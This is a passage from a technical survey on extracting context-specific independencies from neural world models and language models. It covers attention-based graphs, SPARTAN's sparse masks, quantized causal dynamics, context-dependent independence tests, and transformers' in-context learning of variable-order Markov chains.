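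Pitis and colleagues made the bound depend on the state by training a mixture of networks. A gate weights each network according to the state and action, and a penalty pushes each network towards a small bound. To get the graph for a state, they average the networks' bounds using these weights and apply a threshold. This average leaves out the effect of the gate. If one network always outputs 0, another always outputs 1, and y determines their weights, the output depends on y but the averaged bound is zero. In preliminary tests the mixture did worse than a transformer, so they used the transformer in their main experiments.

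### What attention weights show

A transformer world model represents each object as a vector called a token. From its token, each object i gets a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. One attention layer then computes

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for each i. Pitis and colleagues treat the table of weights as a rough Jacobian for the layer. They multiply the tables of successive layers and draw an edge wherever an entry of the product exceeds a threshold. They chose a threshold of 0.05 for a game with bouncing objects by comparing accuracy on validation data, and 0.02 for a version of Pong by inspection.

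An attention weight sets how much of object j's value goes into the sum for object i, but j's effect on i also depends on the value itself. Suppose the relevant ball has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 times its position, while an irrelevant ball has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0. The sum is exactly the relevant ball's position. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 selects only the irrelevant ball, and a lower one selects both. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) makes the same objection, that a network can predict well as long as the weight on the relevant object is not zero, and nothing in training forces that weight to be the largest.

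A tiny attention weight doesn't prove independence either, because j's key depends on j's own state. A distant ball may get a weight near zero but a much larger one when it comes close, which is the same problem as with ReLU.

Pitis and colleagues tested their graphs by using them to create training data. If two recorded steps each contain a group of objects that is independent of the rest, swapping the group between them gives a new, valid step. In Pong, adding 25,000 such steps to 25,000 recorded ones raised an agent's success score from 13.2 to 43.8. With 250,000 recorded steps, the score rose from 78.2 to 85.0.

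Pitis and colleagues also used the transformer's own predictions as training data, which lowered the score to 44.2 with 250,000 recorded steps. The network predicted too poorly to simulate the game but still gave a useful graph. Pong is an easy case, though, because it has only two paddles and a ball. In the game with bouncing objects, the simulator's true graphs gave clearly better results than the learned ones. For two tasks in which a robot pushes or slides objects, they replaced the learned graph with a handwritten rule that treats objects more than 10 cm apart as independent.

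### Sampled masks and a price on paths

Lei and colleagues build the graph into the network instead of reading it off afterwards. In their model, SPARTAN, every attention layer draws a number Aᵢⱼ, either 0 or 1, for each pair of objects, with

P(Aᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The layer multiplies each attention weight by this number, so when Aᵢⱼ = 0, object i receives nothing from j's value. Queries and keys depend on the current state, so the mask does too. Gradients cannot pass through random draws of 0 and 1, so training uses a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax.

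With several layers, an object can influence another through a third. Suppose object 2 reads object 1 in the first layer, and object 3 reads object 2 in the second. Neither mask links objects 1 and 3, but information still flows from 1 to 3. Lei and colleagues therefore compute the path matrix

Ā = (Aᴸ + I) · … · (A² + I) · (A¹ + I),

where Aˡ is the mask of layer l. The identity matrix I is there because each object also keeps its own information from layer to layer. Entry (i, j) of Ā counts the paths from j to i, and the graph has an edge wherever the count is at least 1. In the example, the entry for objects 3 and 1 is 1. If the two layers swapped their masks, it would be 0, because object 3 would read object 2 before object 2 had read anything from object 1. The calculation is close to the product of absolute weights, with a mask for the current state in place of the fixed weights.

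Training minimises the expected number of paths on the condition that the prediction error stays below a target, which is the error of a fully connected model. A multiplier λ enforces the condition:

max over λ > 0, min over the weights, of E[|Ā|] + λ (E[error] − target)

At first λ is large, so the network learns to predict and adds connections. Once the error falls below the target, the penalty on paths counts for more and the network drops connections it doesn't need. Lei and colleagues chose this scheme because a fixed penalty was hard to set, and too large a penalty left the model with no connections.

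Penalising a graph that changes with the state helps keep edges that matter only in rare events. Suppose two balls collide in one step out of 1,000, linking them lowers the error by 2 in that step, and each edge adds a penalty of 0.01 per step. In a fixed graph, the edge would add 0.01 to the loss in every step but lower the error by only 0.002 on average, so training would delete it. A per-input graph can include the edge only in the collision step, where it lowers the error by 2 for a penalty of 0.01.

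The penalty cannot distinguish between inputs that always move together, because an edge from either one gives the same error and the same number of paths. A missing edge in the mask also doesn't prove independence, because changing object j changes its key, which can turn the edge on. The published formula applies the mask to the terms of the sum but not to the denominator of the attention weights, so a masked object can still slightly rescale the other objects' contributions.

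### Counting wrong edges

In simulated environments, the rules determine which objects affect which at every step, so researchers can compare a learned graph with the true one. The usual measure is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. All edges here run from the current state to the next, so none can be reversed, and the SHD is the number of missing edges plus the number of extra ones. If the true graph has edges from the ball to both paddles, and the learned graph has edges from the ball to the left paddle and from the score to the ball, the SHD is 2, because one edge is missing and one is extra.

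Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer and a model that learns one fixed graph for all states. They tested the models on a version of Pong with altered physics, on CREATE, a physics simulation with balls, walls, ladders and cannons, and on recordings of real traffic. In the simulations, each model received images of the separate objects. The prediction errors have different units in each environment.

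| Model | Pong: error | Pong: SHD | CREATE: error | CREATE: SHD | Traffic: error | Traffic: SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Transformer, thresholded attention | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| Fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

The transformer predicts almost as well as SPARTAN, and slightly better on traffic, but its graphs have many more wrong edges. This is despite Lei and colleagues using the true graphs to pick the threshold that gave it the lowest SHD, which is impossible when the true graph is unknown. They accept that thresholded attention is enough in simple environments where the network receives the state directly as numbers, but argue that it fails with images or more complex dynamics. The traffic result is weaker evidence because its reference graphs are human judgements, which Lei and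 colleagues call subjective.

In Pong, the ball affects both paddles at every step, while collisions and goals are rare and each change to the physics directly affects at most one object. A graph in which every object depends only on itself would therefore have roughly two to four wrong edges. SPARTAN's SHD of 1.51 is modestly better than that, and the transformer's 6.37 is worse.

The transformer seems to use the irrelevant objects, so its extra edges are probably not only a fault of the threshold. Lei and colleagues removed objects that had no true effect on the prediction and measured how much the error changed. The transformer's error changed by about 1,140% in Pong and 138% in CREATE, compared with 22% and 74% for the fixed graph. In CREATE, SPARTAN's error changed less than the fixed graph's. However, scenes with missing objects may be unlike anything in training, so part of the change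 may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than dependence on the removed object.

Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025), in *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, trained models with and without the penalty to test what it contributes. They used the same kind of Pong data to train a transformer and a state space model. The state space model processes each object's history separately and uses attention only to exchange information between objects.

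| Model | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁴) | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| State space model with penalty | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| State space model without penalty | 3.46 | 16.40 |
| Transformer with penalty | 5.27 | 11.15 |
| Transformer without penalty | 5.34 | 16.81 |

Removing the penalty raised the state space model's prediction error by about a fifth, which is small compared with the gap between the two designs, but raised its SHD nearly twelvefold. The transformer's prediction error hardly changed. Without the penalty, both designs produced an edge between every pair of objects.

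A network can therefore have a low prediction error even if we can't recover the structure of the environment from it. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for ignoring an irrelevant object if using that object does no harm on the training data. Many networks with different dependencies reach the same error, like the logistic units that split their weight differently between V and W. The penalty selects one with few dependencies. Most networks that people want to explain were trained without such a penalty, so they would give a clean graph only by luck.

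Petri and colleagues' result leaves open whether the structure is missing from the network or only from its mask. Their graph comes from the mask, and without a penalty nothing pushes the mask's entries towards zero. A dense network's output could in principle not depend on an object even though the mask shows an edge, because the value the network receives from that object might be constant. The network's Jacobian might then show fewer dependencies than the mask.

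Petri and colleagues also partly failed to reproduce SPARTAN's results. Their version of the sparse transformer had an SHD of 11.15, compared with the 1.51 reported by Lei and colleagues. The original code was not public, and they attribute the gap to differences in implementation. As they describe it, their mask also holds the probabilities σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) instead of random draws of 0 or 1, which may contribute to the gap. The results show at least that the penalty does not produce good graphs in every implementation.

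### How sparse the true dynamics are

Planted graphs in games with a few objects may make extracting dependencies look easier than it is. Pandaram and colleagues measured the true dependencies in eight robotics tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a widely used set of benchmarks. They recorded a million steps per task using trained agents. Because the simulator is differentiable, they could compute its exact Jacobian at every step, and they counted entries with an absolute value below 10⁻¹² as zero.

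Few dependencies were absent at every recorded step. In four of the eight tasks, no entry of the state Jacobian was always zero. In the others, the share of entries that were always zero was 5.25% for a running cheetah and for a walking robot, 11.72% for a swimmer and 18.75% for a two-joint arm. No entry for the effect of an action was always zero in any task. These shares are upper limits, since an entry that was zero at every recorded step may be nonzero in states the agents never reached.

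Many more dependencies were absent only some of the time, often depending on contact. In a task where a cup must catch a ball on a string, more entries are zero while the string is slack than while it is taut. When a robot finger pushes an object, fewer entries are zero than when the object spins freely. The number of zeros takes only a few values in each task, and the pattern usually lasts for several steps. The dynamics therefore seem to have a limited number of contexts, though these depend on how positions relate to one another, as with Chuck and colleagues' obstacle.

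Pandaram and colleagues then trained ordinary networks with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state and counted the zeros in their Jacobians, this time with a cutoff of 10⁻⁶. The trained networks had more zeros than untrained ones, but far fewer than the true dynamics. Even with an added loss that compared the network's Jacobian with the true one, the share of zeros stayed orders of magnitude too low. A penalty on all the entries of the Jacobian gave more zeros but worse predictions. A loss applied only to entries that should be zero gave more zeros without harming the predictions, but it requires knowing in advance which entries those are.

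The cutoff is strict because these networks use a smooth activation function, so an entry can be 10⁻⁴ where the truth is 0, and it would count as a dependence even though its effect might be negligible. The experiment shows that exact independence does not appear by itself, but it is weaker evidence about approximate independence. It does remove one doubt about Petri and colleagues' result, because it uses the network's derivatives instead of a mask and the true structure still does not appear.

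### Sparse attention and the parameters of a system

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sparse attention to find unknown constants of a physical system, such as masses, damping or spring stiffness, whereas the work described so far started from given variables. An encoder network turns a recorded trajectory into a few numbers. A second network, based on SPARTAN, reproduces the trajectory from these numbers and the starting state. Training minimises the number of paths, provided the reproduction stays accurate.

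Sparsity helps because mixing the constants usually requires more edges. Suppose θ₁ affects only the first state variable and θ₂ only the second. A network could store half their sum and half their difference, which contain the same information. Each state variable would then depend on both numbers, so the graph would have four edges instead of two, and the sparsity penalty would favour the unmixed version.

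Baumgartner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method can recover a parameter (up to relabelling and rescaling) if no other parameter affects everything that it affects. Suppose parameter A affects balls 1 and 2 and parameter B affects only ball 1. Then the method can recover A, since only A affects ball 2, but not B, since A also affects everything that B affects. If B affects ball 1 in some states where A does not, the method can use those states to recover B as well. A graph that changes with the state can therefore identify parameters that a fixed graph cannot.

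They tested this on four simulated systems with eight random seeds each. Two of them, a pair of damped particles and four masses joined by springs, satisfy the condition with a fixed graph. The other two, a particle on a spring that goes slack near the centre and five balls that collide, satisfy it only with state-dependent graphs. The score was the average correlation between each true parameter and its best match among the learned ones, where 1 is perfect.

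All the models reproduced the trajectories about equally well. An ordinary network and an ordinary transformer scored much lower than the sparse models on the first two systems. A model with a fixed sparse graph scored close to 1 on those two systems but failed to recover the parameters of the colliding balls. SPARTAN scored high on all four systems. These systems are small and synthetic, and the method needs to know the number of parameters in advance. Two of SPARTAN's creators took part in the study, so it is not an independent check of the problem Petri and colleagues ran into.

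Training also needed an extra penalty on large attention scores. Transformers tend to develop very peaked attention as they train, which makes the gradients almost vanish, so a network that has first learned to predict with dense connections has trouble rearranging them. This suggests that adding sparsity to a finished network would be difficult.

The ordinary transformer recovered the parameters well for the colliding balls, even without a penalty. Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that attention itself mildly favors sparse connections, which is enough in some simple cases, as Pitis and colleagues had found. The transformer's trajectories were about as accurate in the systems where it failed to recover the parameters, so their accuracy did not show when the learned structure was right.

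## From single inputs to stated contexts

A per-input graph shows which variables matter for one input, but not the condition under which the same variables matter for other inputs. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a home robot. While a door is closed, only the objects in the robot's own room affect what happens next, and once it is open, the objects in the other room matter too. Suppose the door is closed, the lights are on and the robot is near a table, and the graph for this state has edges only from the objects in the robot's room. The graph does not show which of these facts makes the other objects irrelevant. A CSI states that the objects in the other room are irrelevant if the door is closed.

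We could group states that share a graph and look for what they have in common, but this works only if the method returns the same graph throughout a context, which per-input methods don't guarantee. In one of Hwang and colleagues' test environments, each of 11 inputs can affect any of 10 outputs, so a per-input method can return any of 2¹¹⁰ graphs. They call such methods black boxes, because the only way to see which contexts a method has found is to run it on every input.

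### Regions instead of fixed values

*On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition* presents an earlier method from largely the same group. Its contexts are regions like the invariant preimages of Chuck and colleagues, except that points with the same relevant values must share a distribution of Y instead of a single outcome. In the paper's main example, X₁ and X₂ lie between 0 and 1, and Y is X₁ plus noise if X₁X₂ < 1/2 and X₂ plus noise otherwise. Fixing X₁ at 0.3 makes X₂ irrelevant, because the product is then always below 1/2. But no fixed value of X₂ makes X₁ irrelevant, because a small enough X₁ always brings the product below 1/2, where Y depends on X₁. Restricting the inputs to the region X₁X₂ ≥ 1/2 does make X₁ irrelevant.

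A region can also have more than one smallest set of relevant parents. Let Y be X₃ plus noise if X₁ and X₂ are both below 1/2, X₃ plus twice the noise if both are at least 1/2, and X₁ + X₂ + X₃ plus noise otherwise. In the region that combines the first two cases, the distribution of Y depends on X₃ and the noise level, which we can determine from either X₁ or X₂. The paper proves that the smallest set is unique if the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity is not necessary, because the region X₁X₂ < 1/2 is not convex and still has a unique smallest set.

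Neural contextual decomposition divides the input space into such regions and gives each region an index. Conditional on the index, the independence is an ordinary CSI. An auxiliary network learns the division and is trained jointly with a model that predicts Y from only the relevant parents. In the 2023 example, the model would predict Y from X₁ in one region and from X₂ in the other. But the auxiliary network determines separately for each input which edges to switch on, so Hwang and colleagues class the method as per-input.

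### K prototypes, K graphs

Their newer method allows only K different graphs. For a state s and an action a, it works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns s and a into a vector h.
2. The method replaces h with the nearest of K learned vectors, called prototypes. All the prototypes together form the codebook, and the inputs that share a prototype form a group.
3. A decoder network turns the prototype into a probability for each possible edge, and the method draws a graph from these probabilities.
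4. A dynamics model predicts each variable of the next state s′ from the variables with an edge to it and the number of the group.

The decoder receives only the prototype, so every input in a group has the same edge probabilities. With K = 1, the method learns one global graph, like the leave-one-out test of Wang and colleagues. Without step 2, it becomes a per-input method again.

All the parts train together on the loss

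−log p̂(s′ | s, a; A) + λ|A| + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β‖h − sg[e]‖²,

where A is the drawn graph, |A| is its number of edges, e is the chosen prototype and sg[·] marks a value that training treats as fixed. The first two terms reward accurate predictions and charge λ for each edge. The third moves the prototype towards the encodings assigned to it, and the fourth moves the encodings towards their prototype. Hwang and colleagues used K = 16, λ = 0.001 and β = 0.25 in their main experiments.

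Picking the nearest prototype has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient from e to h as if step 2 had changed nothing. If a group's graph leaves out something needed to make a good prediction for an input, the prediction is poor, and the gradient pushes that input's encoding away, possibly into another group.

### What the theorems guarantee

In their theory, Hwang and colleagues score graphs by the average of log p̂(s′ | s, a) − λ|G| over the true distribution, where G is the graph of the group containing (s, a) and the dynamics model has the best possible weights. They prove that, for any fixed division into groups, the graphs with the highest score are the true graphs of those groups if λ is small enough.

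The proof assumes that the state includes every variable that matters, that there are no hidden common causes and that the dynamics model can represent the true distribution exactly. It also assumes that each group has only one smallest set of relevant variables. Two inputs that always move together within a group violate this assumption, as does the noise example above.

The theorem also holds for useless divisions. Hwang and colleagues mention dividing the robot's states into "lights on" and "lights off", where all the objects matter in both groups. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 workshop paper, *Quantized Local Independence Discovery for Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, that in the worst case every group has the same graph as the whole input space.

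We therefore have to use the score to choose the division as well. Suppose each room has three objects and the door is closed half of the time. If we divide by the lights, the robot's next state needs seven edges in each group, six from the objects and one from the door. If we divide by the door, it needs three edges when the door is closed and six when it is open, or 4.5 on average. Both divisions allow equally good predictions, so dividing by the door scores 2.5λ higher. In general, the best-scoring division has the smallest average number of edges possible with K groups.

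A second theorem assumes that the input space consists of H contexts with different graphs, and that no part of a context has fewer edges than the whole context. If K is at least H, each context is exactly a union of groups in the best-scoring division. Extra prototypes may therefore split a context, but no group contains inputs from two contexts.

In the door example, the door does not vary within either group, so it needs no edge, and its influence is now in the choice of group. For discrete variables, this can remove every edge. The table for U, V and W in the first section has three distinct columns, so three prototypes can hold one each and leave all three graphs empty. For parity, two prototypes are enough. The groups are then contexts in the broad sense, like those that Shen and colleagues get by cutting a network's output, and the graphs do not show which parents matter. The theorem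 excludes such cases, but its condition on parts of a context also excludes nearly all discrete systems. A single combination of discrete values is a part of its context in which nothing varies. That part has no edges, so the condition holds only if the whole context has none either.

If λ is too large, the best graph can omit real dependencies, because an edge raises the score only if it improves the average log-probability in its group by more than λ. With λ = 0.001, the best graph leaves out an input that moves the probability of a yes-or-no variable between 0.48 and 0.52, since knowing that input improves the average log-probability by only about 0.0008 nats. Like the average tolerance described earlier, the penalty can therefore hide rare exceptions.

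Both theorems describe the maximum of the score with unlimited data. They don't guarantee that gradient descent finds that maximum, and in the tests with two prototypes it sometimes didn't.

### Planted contexts and unfamiliar inputs

The tests use two environments with planted contexts. In the chemical environment, ten nodes each have one of five colours, and recolouring a node changes the nodes that depend on it. Normally, every node affects all later ones. When the root node is red, only the root affects the others in the "fork" version, and each node affects only the next in the "chain" version. At test time, the root is red and the values of two, four or six other nodes are heavily distorted. In the fork, the distorted nodes do not affect the others.

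In the magnetic environment, a robot arm has to reach a moving ball. A box on the same table attracts the ball only if both are red. At test time, at least one of them is black, and the box is usually far outside the area it occupied during training.

The table shows the percentage of undistorted nodes that each model predicted correctly in the fork version, for each number of distorted nodes. The last column shows the average reward in the magnetic test. Every model had reached a reward of about 8.4 or 8.5 in training.

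| Model | None | Two | Four | Six | Magnetic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.3 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 0.86 |
| True global graph | 89.6 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 0.95 |
| Neural contextual decomposition | 90.1 | 41.6 | 37.5 | 42.3 | 1.31 |
| Learned prototypes (K = 16) | 89.5 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 4.81 |

Without distortion, the models perform almost equally. Giving a model the true global graph helps little, because that graph contains every edge that matters in any context. The prototypes help much more, but their results vary a lot between runs. Over eight runs, the standard deviation is 12 points for the 66.4% result and 3.01 for the reward of 4.81.

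A model that always used the right graph should keep nearly all of its accuracy, because the distorted nodes have no effect on the others in the fork. The prototypes' accuracy instead falls from 89.5% to 49.1%, probably because the encoder still uses the distorted nodes to choose the group, even though the graph removes them from the prediction. More distortion would then put more inputs in the wrong group.

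Hwang and colleagues also compared the graphs. In the fork version with K = 4, every red-root training case in the batch they examined went to the same prototype, whose graph matched the planted fork. Most of the distorted cases went there too. In the magnetic environment, six edges of the global graph should disappear when the ball and box do not attract each other. The prototypes' graph left out all six, while the graph from neural contextual decomposition kept three on familiar inputs and was badly wrong on unfamiliar ones.

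The number of prototypes, K, mattered little above two. With two distorted nodes, the average reward was between 15.0 and 16.1 for K = 4, 8, 16 and 32, compared with 10.95 for neural contextual decomposition. For K = 2 it was 13.4, and the standard deviation was 5.4, compared with 1.4 for K = 32. Two prototypes should be enough for two contexts, but in some runs the encodings kept switching between them, and both prototypes ended up with the global graph. This is a form of codebook collapse, a known problem in which many prototypes converge to the same output. Hwang and colleagues suspect that spare prototypes make it less likely.

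These contexts are easy to find because each depends on the colours of one or two objects. Hwang and colleagues did not test contexts that depend on contact, such as those Pandaram and colleagues observed.

### From a prototype to a condition

This method learns the groups, graphs and predictions together, producing a new network with its contexts built in. It therefore counts as extraction only if the term includes descriptions obtained during training, not just descriptions of networks already trained. It has an advantage over reading a Jacobian, because the dynamics model never receives the variables that a graph leaves out. If two inputs in the same group differ only in those variables, the model makes exactly the same prediction for both when it uses the same graph. As with SPARTAN's masks, though, changing such a variable can still change the graph, here by moving the input into another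 group.

We could also train the method on the predictions of an existing network, as with a surrogate tree. The graphs would then describe that network as far as the copy is faithful to it. Hwang and colleagues do not try this.

Even with perfect graphs, the condition for belonging to a group is "the encoder's output is closer to prototype 3 than to any other". Each prototype is a list of 16 numbers, and we have to run the encoder to find out which inputs are near it. The group becomes a stated context only when somebody describes its members in terms of the original variables, for example as "the door is closed".

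Stating contexts is much easier with K groups than with a separate graph for every input, because we can list the groups and inspect their members. With K = 16 in the magnetic environment, one group consisted of states with a black ball and another of states with a black box. Both contexts are readable and finer than the planted one. However, Hwang and colleagues knew which variables to look at. For an unfamiliar system, we might fit a small decision tree that predicts the group from the inputs. If the tree is accurate, its paths are contexts in the narrow sense; otherwise, the condition is available only through the encoder.

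### Testing for dependence that comes and goes

Statistical tests can also find contexts, starting from data instead of a network. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, consider data in which links appear and disappear over time or space, such as climate records with dry and wet periods, and the context is not among the recorded variables. They give two reasons against the obvious approach of dividing the data into periods that behave alike and finding a graph for each.

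If κ links switch on and off independently, there can be up to 2^κ combinations. The codebook may also need a separate prototype for each combination, because each prototype holds one graph for all the output variables. A house with five doors, each of which matters for a different object, has 32 contexts, and 16 prototypes cannot represent them all. Hwang and colleagues leave a more efficient structure for many contexts to future work. One option would be to give each output variable its own small codebook.

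The other reason is that any division of the data contains mistakes, and with enough data the later tests detect those mistakes. Suppose X and Y are independent in dry periods and have a correlation of 0.8 in wet ones, and 2% of the cases labelled dry are really wet. The correlation among the cases labelled dry is then about 0.016. A standard test will usually miss this with 1,000 cases but almost always detect it with 100,000, which would wrongly suggest that X and Y are dependent in dry periods. In Rabel and Runge's experiments, methods that divide the data first got substantially worse on large data sets.

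Rabel and Runge test each link directly, with three possible answers: independent, dependent, or dependent only in some periods. Existing algorithms for finding causal graphs can use these answers with few changes. In one simulation, one link exists only in the southern half of a 100 × 100 grid and another only in the eastern half. The method returns a single graph with both links marked as changing, instead of one graph for each quadrant. A later step can use this graph to find where each link holds. The method needs an assumption about the pattern, for instance that periods last for a while, because no test can detect every possible kind of change. The experiments cover linear relations between continuous variables.

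*Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* keeps a test for the whole data set but adds a map of where the dependence occurs. One network learns the quantiles of X given the context variables Z, and another learns how they shift when Y is known. The test statistic is how much knowing Y improves the prediction of X. To get a p-value, the method repeatedly replaces Y with random draws from its estimated distribution given Z and counts how often the improvement is at least as large as with the real Y. Shifts in opposite directions do not cancel out, because each improves the prediction. The map shows the contexts and quantiles where Y matters, but the user has to read new contexts off it, and the test gives p-values only for regions the user specifies. Both kinds of test could also be run on values of X drawn from a trained network's output distribution, and the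 result would then describe the network.

Dependence can change even when the rule does not. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Y depends on temperature only above freezing, and winter temperatures never rise above freezing. In the winter data, Y is independent of temperature, although the rule is the same all year. The paper distinguishes a descriptive graph, which omits the edge from temperature to Y in winter because the winter data show no dependence, from a physical graph, which keeps the edge because nothing shows that the rule differs in winter.

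A penalty on edges favours the descriptive graph. If every winter day in the training data is at or below freezing and every summer day is above it, the groups "winter" and "at or below freezing" contain the same cases and get the same score. The encoder may learn either grouping, and the two give different predictions on the first warm day in winter. Rabel and colleagues point out that data can settle which grouping is right only where the contexts overlap, which here means having winter and summer days at the same temperature. The rest of the graph sometimes helps too, because a rule that changes with the season itself must have the season as a direct cause.

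## Local dependencies in language models

The networks discussed so far have a fixed list of parents. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it, so it is a functional CPT whose list of parents grows with the text. Its table would be too large to write out. With the vocabulary of 32,678 tokens used in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), a table over just the last seven tokens would have about 4 × 10³¹ columns. Many of those columns may be nearly equal, because the last two or three tokens often largely determine what can come next.

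### Trees over the most recent symbols

A Markov chain of order k generates a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the last k symbols. In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of symbols that matter depends on what those symbols are. Take sequences of a and b in which the next symbol depends on the last one if that was a, and on the last two if it was b (the numbers are only for illustration):

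| Last two symbols | aa | ba | ab | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(next = a) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first two columns are equal, so the second-last symbol is irrelevant when the last symbol is a. A tree that tests the last symbol first, and the second-last only if the last is b, has three leaves instead of the table's four columns. This tree CPT applies at every position of the sequence.

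*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) describes a variable-order Markov chain by the set of endings at the leaves of its tree, here a, ab and bb. Every sufficiently long sequence has exactly one of these endings. The paper's example uses three symbols and has the endings b, c, aa, ba and ca, so five leaves replace the nine columns for all two-symbol endings.

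These trees always test the most recent symbol first, which limits the independencies they can show. If the next symbol depended only on the second-last one, the table would have two distinct columns, but the tree would still need all four leaves. An ordinary tree CPT could test only the second-last symbol, so it would need just two leaves.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) includes chains in which the distribution after a long ending varies randomly around the distribution after its shorter ending. In such a chain, the columns for aa and ba would be close but almost never identical, so the chain would have approximate CSIs at best.

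### Transformers trained on random trees

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on sequences over three symbols. A randomly drawn tree generated each sequence, with each symbol depending on at most the five before it, and the networks processed up to 1,536 symbols at a time. The test sequences came from new trees, so a network could predict them well only by inferring the tree from the sequence itself, which is called in-context learning.

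The best possible predictor for this task is an algorithm from data compression called context-tree weighting. It doesn't commit to one tree. With a maximum order of D, its prediction is

P(next = s) = Σₗ ωₗ · (nₗ(s) + α) / Σᵣ (nₗ(r) + α), for l = 0, …, D,

where nₗ(s) is how often symbol s has followed the last l symbols so far, α is a small constant, and ωₗ is the probability, given the sequence so far, that the correct leaf is the ending of length l.

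Suppose D = 2, α = 0.5 and the sequence ends in *ba*. Overall, *a* and *b* have each occurred 20 times. After *a*, the next symbol was *a* eight times and *b* twice. After *ba*, it was *a* three times and *b* twice. The three estimates of P(next = *a*) are 0.50, 0.77 and 0.58. With weights of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, the prediction is 0.73. With the same counts and weights, the prediction for a sequence ending in *aa* would be 0.78, because *a* has followed *aa* all five times.

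The two predictions differ even if the true columns for aa and ba are equal. The optimal predictor therefore lacks the source's exact CSI, because a finite sequence never quite rules out a longer ending. The difference shrinks as the sequence grows.

Transformers with two or more layers stayed close to the optimal predictor across the whole window, and the gains levelled off at four layers. A one-layer transformer did only slightly better than predicting from each symbol's overall frequency. Kneser-Ney smoothing, a standard method that blends estimates but mostly relies on one fixed order, also did poorly.

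Each layer of these transformers has eight heads, each with its own attention weights. Some heads, mostly in the first two layers, attended to positions a fixed short distance back, which suggests that they copy recent symbols to the current position. Other heads, from the second layer upwards, attended to earlier places where the most recent symbols had also occurred. For the two positions that Zhou and colleagues examined in one head, the attended places were exactly those that matched the last three symbols. Collecting the symbols that followed at those places gives the statistics in the formula.

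Attention alone was not enough to compute the weights ωₗ, which depend on counts. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head returns proportions instead of counts, and 3 out of 4 looks the same as 300 out of 400. Zhou and colleagues built the first two layers by hand to collect chosen statistics and trained only the part that combines them. Removing the counts made the predictions worse. With them, the hand-built version performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer, which supports their reading of the attention patterns but doesn't prove that the trained network uses the same steps.

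Induction heads are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the most recent tokens and attend to what came next. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva et al., 2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads for Markov chains of any fixed order. In experiments in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), transformers learned such chains in stages, and the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

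The weights contain a procedure for estimating a tree from the text, not any particular tree, and every earlier symbol can affect the estimate. The CSIs of the source hold once we know its tree and probabilities, but the network has to infer both, so distant symbols remain parents of its prediction. We could still extract an approximate tree for one sequence by varying its last few symbols and keeping the rest fixed. Zhou and colleagues compared losses and attention patterns instead.

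### An independence that survives contrary data

A more direct way to test whether a transformer has learned an independence is to give it data that violates that independence. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences from a vocabulary of 64 tokens, where each token stands for a pair (u, v) and both parts have eight possible values. The next u depends only on the current u, and the next v only on the current v, so two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities replace one 64 × 64 table. This conditional independence holds in every context, but the same kind of test could work for CSIs.

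After training, they shuffled the 64 labels at random, so the two parts no longer developed independently. A predictor that keeps treating them as independent can never learn the new pattern fully, however long the sequence is. Feder and Urbanke calculated the loss this would cause, in bits per token above a predictor that knows the source:

| Test source | Calculated limit | Optimal predictor for the training sources | Transformer |
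|---|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated transitions | 0.966 | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| More concentrated transitions | 2.237 | 2.299 | 2.309 |

The last two columns show measurements after 1,024 tokens. The transformer has almost exactly the same loss as a predictor with the independence built in, so it seems to have learned the independence and to keep assuming it when the data contradict it. But the comparison uses average loss and does not test whether each prediction splits into two independent parts.

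Network size and the amount of training can affect whether there is an independence to extract. In a harder version with 16 labels, the assignment of pairs to labels changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers were 0.143 and 0.134 bits worse than a predictor that knew the source, while a predictor that ignored the pairs was 0.124 bits worse. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as many sequences were 0.040 bits worse in both runs, close to the optimal gap of 0.038.

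### Rules that keep, drop or ignore tokens

Nobody knows the true tree for natural text, if there is one, so researchers compare a model's predictions with simple rules. The usual measure of the difference is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. *In-Context Language Learning (2024)* uses it to study transformers on artificial languages. A large transformer's predictions were on average 0.21 from those of a 3-gram model, which uses the last two tokens, and 0.36 from the language's true distribution. A small network that learned to weight several n-gram estimates came closer to the transformer than the 3-gram model did.

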